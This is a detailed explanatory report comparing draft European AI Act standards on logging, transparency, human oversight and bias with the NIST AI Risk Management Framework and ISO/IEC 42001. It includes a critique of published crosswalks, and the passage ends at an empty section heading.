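# European AI trustworthiness standards compared with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

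## What the three sets of documents are, and whose risks they address

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its main product requirements on high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose or the product it belongs to. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Among other things, a provider must build in logging and human oversight, examine its data for bias, and inform deployers. Deployers are the organisations and people who use the system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. The Act states these duties in general terms, and two of Europe's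 official standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards that fill in the detail.

Many companies had adopted another framework or standard before the European standards existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for the management system (the policies, roles and processes) through which an organisation handles AI. How useful work done under either document is for meeting the European standards depends first on what kind of document each one is.

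### JTC 21 and its drafts

CEN and CENELEC do this work in a joint technical committee, JTC 21. The committee both adopts international standards and writes its own for European needs, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page. But JTC 21 turned down joint development with ISO and IEC for two of the key standards that the AI Act calls for, the European Trade Union Confederation reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). That is one reason the European texts do not simply repeat the international ones.

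The committee has five working groups: a strategic advisory group (WG 1), then groups on operational aspects (WG 2), engineering aspects (WG 3), foundational and societal aspects (WG 4) and cybersecurity (WG 5). WG 4 drafts the series called the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The plan for the series has changed. An earlier data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still online in November 2025, had two parts, the first on logging, transparency and human oversight together and the second on accuracy and robustness. WG 4 has since split them up. By December 2026 the parts stood as follows:

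- **Part 1, logging.** JTC 21 submitted the draft to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date.
- **Part 2, transparency.** Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 list, has it under development. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, from a project that follows the work of standards experts, gives its scope but no stage.
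- **Part 3, human oversight.** The German standards body opened its national project on 29 May 2026, a day after Part 1 went to enquiry, and issued the text as a German draft in September, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry. That points strongly to an enquiry draft.
- **Part 4, accuracy.** This looks like the least advanced. A second entry, also under StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has a scope and three convenors but no stage, and the July 2026 list omits the part altogether.

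Robustness no longer appears in the titles. A fifth part would be the obvious place for it. The July list doesn't include one, but it also lacks Part 4, so the omission is weak evidence that there is no fifth part.

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, comes from WG 3, the engineering group, and is not part of the series. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an edition dated November 2026. The draft still belongs in any comparison with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 because it deals with the same concerns about how a system treats people.

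These texts are unfinished, and at least one cross-reference is out of date. The logging draft (Part 1) and the risk management draft, prEN 18228, both of May 2026, each list the other as a normative reference, meaning a document whose content counts as part of the requirements. But prEN 18228 still cites Part 1 under its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", so a provider can't tell from the citation whether the risk management standard brings in only the logging requirements or the other two subjects as well. The editors will presumably fix this, but for now the clause numbers and cross-references in any of these drafts are an unreliable basis for a compliance programme.

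### From the Commission's request to presumption of conformity

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one that the Commission set in June 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

Such a request lists the legal provisions that need standards and sets target dates. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the steps that follow. (Bisconti appears to be the person StandICT.eu lists among the experts on the transparency part, so this is partly an insider's account.) Experts draft in the working groups under national delegations, using a controlled vocabulary in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Independent consultants appointed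 by the Commission check how the draft maps onto the law. The draft then goes to the enquiry and, in the ordinary procedure, to a second, formal vote.

For the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC have shortened this last stage. If the enquiry result is positive, they skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 begins preparing straight after publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) presents this as exceptional and temporary, but it may become the usual practice. CEN's reform, *Improving the EN Development Process*, makes direct publication after a positive enquiry the default for European standards, with a formal vote only where the committee makes technical changes. The first changes under the reform are due in the last quarter of 2026. Skipping the vote makes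 the enquiry drafts more important than drafts usually are, because a flaw that a national body points out in 2026 could remain in the first published edition.

Public scrutiny of the drafting is also limited. National standards bodies run public consultations, which the Council of the EU describes as open to all interested parties, but most of the drafting happens in committee. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop harmonised AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

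A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains legal effect under the AI Act only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard (one that the standards bodies adopted at the Commission's request to support EU law) gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai stress that the provider still has a duty to comply. The burden of proof shifts, however, because the provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. By October 2026, the Commission had cited only one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems. It had not cited any part of prEN 18229 or the drafts on bias and risk management.

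Annex ZA, a table at the back of the standard, links the standard's clauses to provisions of the AI Act and determines how much a provider may presume. The annex is labelled "informative", meaning that it imposes no requirements, but it sets the limits of the presumption. If it links a standard to the Act's article on logging, a provider that follows the relevant clauses can presume that it satisfies that article, but can presume nothing about data quality, for example. Bisconti and Galisai want the links made clause by clause, because a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely. The May 2026 drafts on logging and on risk management both contain an Annex ZA. Neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 has one, and following them gives a company no presumption under the Act.

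An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the amendment cleared the Council in late June. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. If Part 1 does appear at the end of May 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months with the final text, less the time the Commission takes to cite it.

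### The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

The AI RMF is guidance, which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes as voluntary, independent of sector and usable by organisations of any size. Its first part covers how to think about AI risk and sets out seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias.

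The second part, the Core, has four functions. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and culture of the whole organisation. The other three apply to particular systems. In Map, the organisation establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect. In Measure, it tests and tracks the risks, and in Manage, it ranks them and decides what to do. Each function has categories, which contain numbered outcomes called subcategories, such as Measure 2.11 on fairness and bias. An organisation chooses which outcomes to pursue and how far. NIST issues no certificate for using the framework, and there is no pass or fail.

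NIST posted a notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page in June 2026 that it was revising the framework, but it had not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 edition remains the one to compare against. One known purpose of the revision is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as the White House instructed in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The instruction does not name the fairness characteristic or Measure 2.11, but the passages around them seem the most likely to change, and those passages correspond to the European draft on bias. NIST is also supplementing the framework with separate documents. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

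The NIST AI Risk Management Framework could be renamed. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. Within a day or so, NIST retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the framework under its old title.

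ISO/IEC 42001, unlike the AI RMF, contains requirements that an auditor can check. These are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the structure of all ISO management system standards: the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are safeguards on matters such as data, the system life cycle, suppliers and information for users, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. An organisation can leave out some of these controls, but it must compare the measures it has chosen with the list and justify any omissions. An independent body can certify the management system, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for the certifiers.

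An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation, within the scope that organisation has defined, rather than any one AI system. Under the AI Act, the system itself must meet the requirements, for example a CV-sorting tool in the version on the market. A company can therefore run an excellent management system and still ship a product that fails those requirements.

### Three ideas of risk

All three approaches rest on risk management but mean different things by it. The European meaning comes from product safety. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Such interference can be psychological, societal or economic, and it counts even if the people affected never find out. Damage to property, the environment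 or critical infrastructure counts only where it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The draft does not cover risks to the organisation itself, such as fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

The process begins with a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider uses that policy to set criteria for each residual risk (what remains after safeguards) and separate criteria for the overall residual risk. It identifies hazards in the system's intended purpose and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, estimates and evaluates the risks, applies safeguards in an order of preference, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It keeps collecting information after the product goes on sale and acts on it. The scheme resembles risk management for medical devices, and the draft takes its definition of the risk management file directly from EN ISO 14971, the risk standard for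 that industry.

The draft prEN 18228 requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix an acceptable level itself. Bisconti and Galisai defend this approach for standards that apply to every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They would leave thresholds to sector-specific standards. That is reasonable, but where no sector standard exists, the provider sets its own threshold, and it is hard to see what an agreed threshold for fundamental rights would look like. The draft has annexes on criteria for interference with rights and on the evidence behind acceptability criteria, but both are informative only.

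Like the European draft, the AI RMF prescribes no acceptable level of risk. Subcategory Map 1.5 instead calls on the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. The framework takes a wider view than the European draft of who can be harmed, counting individuals, groups, communities, society and the environment, and also organisations. However, the organisation that sets the tolerance may not be the one that suffers most of the harm. When a hiring tool rejects qualified people, for example, the applicants suffer most of the harm, but the company sets the tolerance. The organisation can weigh that harm against its own aims, although the framework says that development and deployment should stop where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risk is present.

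ISO/IEC 42001 requires two assessments. The risk assessment, which the organisation ties to its own AI objectives, considers consequences for the organisation as well as for individuals and societies. The AI system impact assessment covers only what developing, providing or using the system could do to individuals, groups and societies, and the organisation must take its results into account in the risk assessment. The impact assessment is closer to the European analysis than anything else in ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, but it does not by itself require a product to meet an acceptance criterion before it goes on sale.

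Suppose a company's CV-sorting tool ranks older applicants too low. Under prEN 18228, the company would treat this as possible interference with the right to non-discrimination, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with criteria it had already set. It would not consider its own legal exposure. Under the AI RMF, the company could put the harm to applicants and the damage to its own reputation in the same assessment and measure both against its risk tolerance. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the harm to applicants would appear in the impact assessment and a possible lawsuit in the risk assessment. If the company recorded the problem only as "discrimination claims: medium", it would have to redo the analysis from the applicants' side to follow prEN 18228. A proper impact assessment would supply much of the information, but the company would still have to write the acceptance criteria.

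## Logging, transparency, human oversight and bias compared

If the CV-sorting tool does rank older applicants too low, the company will need records of what the tool did. Employers who bought it will need to know how far to trust its rankings, their recruiters will need a way to overrule it, and someone should have tested it for bias before it went on sale. JTC 21 covers these four subjects in four drafts, and more public information is available about some than others. A sample of the logging draft includes several requirements. The oversight draft's table of contents shows what each clause is about but not what a provider must do. For transparency and bias, the comparison relies on scope statements and the AI Act itself.

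| Subject | European draft | Basis for the comparison | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | prEN 18229-1, May 2026 | Sample of the opening clauses, table of contents | Measure 2.4 | A.6.2.8 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2, undated | Scope, Article 13 of the Act | Map 2.2, Measure 2.8 and 2.9 | A.8.2 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3, 2026 | Table of contents, Article 14 of the Act | Govern 3.2, Map 3.5 | A.9.2 to A.9.4 |
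| Bias | prEN 18283, November 2026 | Scope, Article 10 of the Act | Measure 2.11 | A.5.2 to A.5.5 |

### Logging

The main requirement in CEN's draft logging standard applies to the product. The AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. An event is a change of state or circumstances, or the absence of an expected change, such as a missed nightly data update. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which it has changed so much that the original conformity assessment no longer holds. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use. Remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces of passers-by against a watchlist, has a separate clause with headings on the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who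 review the matches.

To set its logging requirements, a provider first decides what degree of traceability suits the system's intended purpose. It then checks the characteristics of the hazardous situations in its risk analysis against a table, which determines the extra requirements. Under the table's first row, if any of these situations could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. The provider of a CV-sorting tool would have to decide whether missing out on a job counts as irreversible harm. If it does, the Act's general six-month minimum for keeping logs could be far too short, because a pattern of age discrimination may take years to surface.

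The draft also gives traceability a specific meaning under Article 12, the Act's article on record-keeping. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough of the system's behaviour from the logs to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft has further clauses on storage, protection of the logs and privacy, but it isn't clear from their headings how a provider should reconcile long retention with the privacy of the people in the records.

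Measure 2.4 of the AI RMF calls for monitoring the functionality and behaviour of the system and its components in production, but it doesn't mention logs. A company could do this with a dashboard that shows weekly averages and deletes the underlying records, which would leave it unable to reconstruct individual decisions.

Control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to the European requirements. The organisation must decide in which phases of the life cycle to keep event logs, and must at least keep them while the system is in use. But it has wide discretion over which events to log and how long to keep the logs. NIST lists a crosswalk between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001 that pairs Measure 2.4 with the guidance for this control. A company with this control in place probably has the logging infrastructure it needs for Europe, but it would still have to review each of its hazardous situations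 and adjust the logged events and retention periods accordingly.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, links the European draft more directly to international work, because the draft lists it as a normative reference. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a set of common capabilities and requirements, with an information model for logged events, for use alongside a risk management system. ISO and IEC led the work, with a parallel European process. ETUC expected the standard to support Article 12 at least in part, if the Commission assesses it favourably.

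The same newsletter reports that CEN and CENELEC were also considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European standard, but did not intend to harmonise it under the Act. For logging, a company that wants to use an international standard towards compliance in Europe would therefore do better to build to ISO/IEC 24970 than to rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### Transparency

Under Article 13 of the Act, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Most of this information reaches them through the instructions for use. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German electrotechnical association, summarises the required content:

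- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations;
- any changes that the provider has determined in advance;
- the human oversight measures;
- the hardware, other operating requirements and maintenance;
- the logging mechanisms.

The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and suit the competence of the people who deploy the system.

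The transparency draft, prEN 18229-2, should turn this list into something a provider can follow. Its scope covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, but does not specify how much detail a deployer will receive. For example, the Act requires the provider to report performance for particular groups only where appropriate, and a standard would help most by specifying when that is. An employer buying a CV-sorting tool would learn little from one overall accuracy figure if the errors fell mainly on applicants over fifty.

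Requirements for the instructions for use will come from Part 2 and from clauses in the logging and oversight drafts, so a provider will have to write one manual that satisfies all three standards.

Of the AI RMF subcategories, Map 2.2 overlaps most with Article 13. Under Map 2.2, the organisation documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help the relevant "AI actors" make decisions. That term covers everyone with a role in the system's life cycle, including the developer's own staff. An internal document that no customer sees could therefore satisfy part of Map 2.2 without helping to meet Article 13.

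Under Measure 2.9, the organisation explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context. This measure emphasises explaining the model more than Article 13 does, and following it could help a provider write the manual. Measure 2.8 is further from the European duty because it covers examining and documenting the risks associated with transparency and accountability, which an organisation can do without informing anyone outside.

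Control A.8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to determine what information users need and provide it. The guidance for this control suggests much of what Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires, including the system's purpose, limitations and accuracy, the need for human oversight, and when to override the system. A company that followed all of this guidance would already have most of the instructions for use that the Act requires. However, it could also have judged some of those items unnecessary, whereas a provider under the Act starts from a fixed list.

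Another ISO text could help a company organise all this information. ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO's *Information technology* (2025) lists as published in November 2025, is a taxonomy of the information elements that different people may need about an AI system. The contents list of an earlier draft, in DIN's *Informationstechnologie* (2024), divides them into four levels:

- **Context:** effects on society and the environment, including workplace practices and consumer needs.
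- **System:** intended purposes, capabilities, limitations, recommended and excluded uses, and logging.
- **Model:** the technology and algorithm, down to hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and computing costs.
- **Dataset:** provenance, properties, preparation, and known biases and limitations.

CEN and CENELEC have adopted the ISO text as EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025. Adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity, and the public descriptions of Part 2 do not mention the taxonomy, so any formal link between the taxonomy and Part 2 is uncertain. A provider could still use the taxonomy to check its documentation for gaps, but it would need Article 13, and eventually Part 2, to decide which of the taxonomy's elements a deployer must receive.

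### Human oversight

Article 14 of the Act lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The right level depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains. The oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on which the CEN enquiry in Germany closed on 7 October 2026, sorts the measures into three categories. Going by the headings, they differ mainly in when a person becomes involved:

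- **Retrospective review.** A person checks outputs afterwards. A recruiter might look through a sample of last week's rejections.
- **Alert-triggered intervention.** A notification prompts someone to step in, for example when the tool suddenly rejects far more older applicants than usual.
- **Continuous monitoring.** A person follows the system while it runs, as a surgeon would with robotic equipment.

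Before these categories, the CEN table of contents lists clauses on risk scenarios and the "reaction timeframe". Presumably the provider works out how quickly an error could cause harm and chooses a measure that leaves enough time to respond. Retrospective review can work for a shortlist that nobody has acted on yet, but not for a surgical robot. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and another covers overload and conflict. A further clause covers limits to residual risk where the deployer carries out the measures, which suggests that a provider can leave only a limited amount of risk for deployers to handle.

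The draft then lists four functions for the person in charge. In a hiring tool, a recruiter could disregard a ranking by deciding without it, override it with a different choice, or reverse a rejection the tool had already issued. The remaining function, a transition to a safe state, might mean the tool stops sending rejections and holds the applications for a person to read. The functions follow Article 14 closely, but a table of contents can't show how fast or reliable they must be.

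The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and another on testing for it. VDE describes Article 14 as requiring the prevention of this bias, but the Act only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A provider could test for the bias by planting some obviously wrong rankings and counting how many the recruiters catch, which would be much better evidence than a warning in the manual. However, the two clauses share a single page with the start of the next topic, so the draft is unlikely to contain a detailed test protocol.

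The most specific rules again cover remote biometric identification. Under the Act, nobody may act on a match from certain systems until at least two competent people have verified it separately, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The draft adds clauses on technically blocking the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent of each other.

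In the AI RMF, Govern 3.2 and Map 3.5 cover how a company organises human oversight. Under Govern 3.2, the company has policies that define and separate the roles of people who work with and oversee AI systems. Under Map 3.5, it defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes in line with those policies. It could do both without adding an override function to the product.

Two other outcomes in the framework are closer to the European override and safe-state functions. Measure 2.6 includes a demonstration that the system can fail safely and metrics for response times when it fails. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. No subcategory calls for a test of automation bias.

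ISO/IEC 42001's controls A.9.2 to A.9.4 require an organisation to define processes and objectives for responsible AI use, and to use each system as described in its documentation. The guidance mentions human reviewers with authority to override the system's decisions. In the AI Act's terms, these controls mostly concern a deployer, such as the employer using the CV tool. Control A.6.1.3, on processes for responsible design and development, would be more useful to the company that makes the tool. The NIST-listed crosswalk pairs this control with both Govern 3.2 and Map 3.5. An auditor can confirm that such a process exists, but a provider under Part 3 would also have to show that the override works.

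ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight, was in its final ballot in February 2026, according to ETUC. Its guidance on human control and monitoring may help providers design their measures, but guidance is a weaker basis for agreement than the requirements in ISO/IEC 24970.

### Bias

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their datasets for possible bias and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate certain kinds of it. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers its assessment and treatment. According to DIN's project entry, the draft applies to bias in any data used to build or assess the system and to bias that comes from the algorithm. In the CV-sorting tool, data bias could come from old hiring records in which employers rarely chose anyone over fifty, and algorithmic bias could come from a designer's choice of scoring method. The related draft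 prEN 18284 defines metrics for dataset quality, including how representative the data are.

The scope of prEN 18283 refers to bias that the provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification of the system. Job applicants have no say in that specification. If an employer specified a preference for recent graduates, low rankings for older applicants would follow from the design and might not count as "unwanted". This gap may be small, because the scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, and discrimination law applies whatever the specification contains. Still, a good result under prEN 18283 would not prove that a tool is free of unlawful discrimination.

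Under Measure 2.11 of the AI RMF, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Deciding how to respond to them falls under the Manage function. The AI RMF defines bias more broadly than the European draft on bias, including systemic bias in institutions and society and human cognitive bias as well as computational and statistical bias. The European draft on human oversight covers part of human cognitive bias in its clauses on automation bias.

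ISO/IEC 42001 has no separate control for bias testing. Its impact assessment controls require a process for assessing consequences (A.5.2), documentation of the results (A.5.3), and assessments of the effects on individuals and groups (A.5.4) and on society (A.5.5). An assessor could use these to conclude that a hiring tool might disadvantage older applicants without measuring whether it does. The data quality control, A.7.4, is more technical and may lead a company to run bias tests. ISO also has a more specific document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, which ISO's *Information technology* (2024) describes as a set of techniques for identifying, mitigating and monitoring unwanted bias in systems that classify people or things or predict numbers.

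The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 set no numerical fairness threshold. The scope of prEN 18283 doesn't mention one either, though the standard itself could still include one. A single figure for all high-risk systems looks unlikely because the risk management draft leaves providers to set their own acceptance criteria.

It would also be hard to choose what to measure. Suppose 200 younger and 100 older people apply for jobs, and the tool shortlists 60 of the younger group and 18 of the older. The shortlisting rates are 30% and 18%, so older applicants are shortlisted at 0.6 times the rate of younger ones. Now suppose that 80 of the younger applicants and 24 of the older ones were qualified, and that everyone on the shortlist was. The tool then shortlisted 75% of the qualified people in each group. It fails a test of equal shortlisting rates but passes a test of equal treatment among the qualified.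 The second test depends on the employer's judgement of who is qualified, which may itself be biased.

Someone has to choose between such measures, and the choice depends on what one thinks equality requires. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, object that the AI Act hands many such questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Like other critics, they describe a dilemma: CEN and CENELEC arguably lack the legitimacy to answer these questions themselves, but if they look for consensus among groups with opposing interests, they may never find it. The resulting standard could be too vague to guide anyone, or so prescriptive that it fails in many of the settings where companies use AI.

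Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made a related complaint to the European Ombudsman. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and that the public should know whom the experts work for. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, that it reviews each standard before citing it, and that the European Parliament or a member state can object formally after citation. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

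Davis and Schmidt also give reasons for using standards. Legislators can't work out every technical detail in such a fast-moving field, and a common method gives companies legal certainty. European bodies can also work from EU fundamental rights law without first reaching worldwide agreement on what fairness means. In its January 2025 draft of the revised request, the Commission instructed CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights and warned against uncritical use of ISO material that might conflict with the Act.

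These replies address the concern about supervision better than the concern about who makes the value judgement. The Commission maintains that it can check a standard against the law but has no power to interfere in its technical content, yet choosing a fairness measure is both a technical decision and a judgement about rights. If the standard left the measure and threshold open, the provider would choose them, with a commercial interest in the result and even less public legitimacy than a standards committee. Organisations using the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 already make this choice themselves.

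## What published crosswalks show and where they fail

A company that already uses the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 and wants to sell in Europe will probably start with a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of one framework with related parts of another. A crosswalk can save a lot of reading, but it can also mislead, because people tend to assume that work done for one clause also covers the clause listed beside it.

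### How to make a crosswalk, and how to read one

The usual way to make a crosswalk is to list the parts of one document down the left side of a table, search the other document for passages on the same subject, and enter their numbers on the right. The choice of starting document affects what the table leaves out. If the AI RMF is on the left, each of its outcomes gets a row, but an ISO control that resembles none of them never appears, and nothing in the table shows that it is missing.

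A matched row in a crosswalk suggests that its author thought the two passages covered related subjects. Readers can't tell from the match alone whether the passages require the same thing, whether both are binding, or whether work done under one is enough for the other.

Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, applied a stricter method to the AI Act. They broke the text into indivisible requirements and recorded them in an open database that can be queried and linked to standards. They count a match as partial if the two texts define a concept differently, or if one requires what the other only recommends. They extracted 118 requirements from the provider duties in a draft of the Act. These requirements used 23 terms that the draft didn't define, including "human oversight", "logs" and "risk", so anyone matching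 them to a standard had to take definitions from elsewhere.

The mapping is out of date. It is based on the draft Act and the general template for ISO management system standards, not the full text of ISO/IEC 42001. Its test for a partial match is still useful, but few published tables give enough information to apply it.

### NIST's public list

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page had about a dozen entries in late June 2026. NIST made a few, but most came from users of the framework, including Microsoft, the software trade group BSA, the US standards committee INCITS, and organisations in Singapore, Japan and South Korea. NIST states that a listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other document, or that either document comprehensively covers the other.

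NIST staff review each submitted crosswalk against three conditions. The crosswalk must reflect the AI RMF accurately, it must not advertise a product or service, and the document it compares with the AI RMF must be free to use online. None of these conditions requires a check that the crosswalk represents the other document accurately. NIST also seems to apply the free-access condition loosely, because five of the entries concern ISO standards, which ISO sells.

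In late June the list had no table for any JTC 21 draft, and its only entry on EU law dated from January 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In that entry, NIST relates the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the proposed Act, the OECD's AI recommendation and two US government documents. Characteristics such as fairness and safety are too broad to help a provider decide, for example, what an override function must do.

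### Two rows of Microsoft's table

Microsoft based the listed crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001 on the final draft of the standard. The crosswalk for ISO/IEC 23894, the risk guidance, was also based on a final draft. INCITS revised that one in August 2025, but Microsoft's original ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk was still listed in June 2026.

The copy of Microsoft's crosswalk that NIST hosts contains the full text of each AI RMF subcategory but only clause numbers and titles from the ISO standard. It doesn't explain the matches or rate how close they are. Many of the ISO entries come from Annex B, which is guidance, so a reader has to look up the corresponding control in Annex A to find out what an organisation must do.

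Microsoft matches Map 3.5, on human oversight processes, with the guidance on responsible design and development processes (B.6.1.3), technical documentation (B.6.2.7), and documentation and information for users (B.8.2). These matches are sensible because the maker of a CV-sorting tool, for example, could decide during design when a recruiter must look at a ranking, record the decision in the technical documentation, and explain it in the manual.

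But the Map 3.5 row omits the guidance on responsible use in B.9, where ISO/IEC 42001 mentions human reviewers who can override a decision. The crosswalk lists part of B.9 under Govern 3.2 instead. An employer who checked only the Map 3.5 row for how to oversee the tool would miss the most relevant passage.

Microsoft matches Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, only with the guidance on assessing impacts on individuals and groups (B.5.4) and on society (B.5.5). The row omits data quality (B.7.4) and verification and validation (B.6.2.4), where a company would more naturally measure bias. Microsoft matches data quality with Measure 2.3 on performance, and verification with Measure 2.5 on validity and reliability. A team that followed the Measure 2.11 row literally could finish its bias work under ISO/IEC 42001 without comparing shortlisting rates.

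The guidance in B.5.4 also appears in at least 16 rows, matched to outcomes as different as the diversity of the team making decisions (Govern 3.1) and risks related to transparency (Measure 2.8). One impact assessment could contribute to all of these outcomes, but it is unlikely to fully achieve any of them.

Microsoft's crosswalk also contains plain mistakes. It labels B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and it lists Govern 5.2 twice with different matches. Anyone with the standard open can correct these in minutes, but the judgements about which subjects belong together are much harder to check.

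### From matching topics to matching requirements

Suppose a company adds prEN 18229-3, the European draft on human oversight, to Microsoft's Map 3.5 row. The draft lists a function for overriding the system's output. Every entry in the row now concerns human oversight, so the match looks natural. The company then checks a version of the CV tool that has no override function.

| Entry in the extended row | What has to exist | Could the tool's maker pass without an override function? |
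|---|---|---|
| Map 3.5 | A defined, assessed and documented oversight process | Yes, with a written review procedure |
| A.6.1.3, A.6.2.7 and A.8.2 | A design process, technical documentation and user information | Yes, if these are in order |
| Override function in prEN 18229-3 | A function in the product that a person can use | Presumably not |

Conversely, if the tool had an excellent override function but its maker had no documented oversight process, the tool would do well on the European entry while the company would fall short of Map 3.5. Both provisions are about human oversight, but meeting one doesn't imply meeting the other.

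Linking rows because they share an entry makes the problem worse. Microsoft matches the same guidance on user information with both Map 3.5, on human oversight, and Measure 3.3, on letting users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes. A company that built its own table from these links could end up treating a complaints form as human oversight.

European standards are more likely to contain product requirements because of how the Commission reviews them. It uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which the European Commission described to the Ombudsman in February 2026. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it, and tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively. An outcome such as Map 3.5 would struggle to pass. (The quality management standard, EN 18286, must be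 something of an exception, since the provider's own processes are its subject.)

The Commission compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act and found the standard unsuitable for that article, because the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. Almost any crosswalk would pair them, since both are about management systems. The Commission's finding is much stronger evidence than a table by an outside company, because the Commission decides which standards to cite.

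Governments were once more hopeful about alignment. The EU and the US agreed a joint roadmap on AI risk management in 2022 and began developing common terminology through their Trade and Technology Council, and the OECD worked on interoperability between risk frameworks in 2023. Hernandez and colleagues thought detailed mappings might eventually support equivalence agreements between the EU and other jurisdictions. Common terms are still useful, but they did not resolve the Commission's objection on Article 17, which concerned the underlying concepts.

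### Dhiman's eight shared domains

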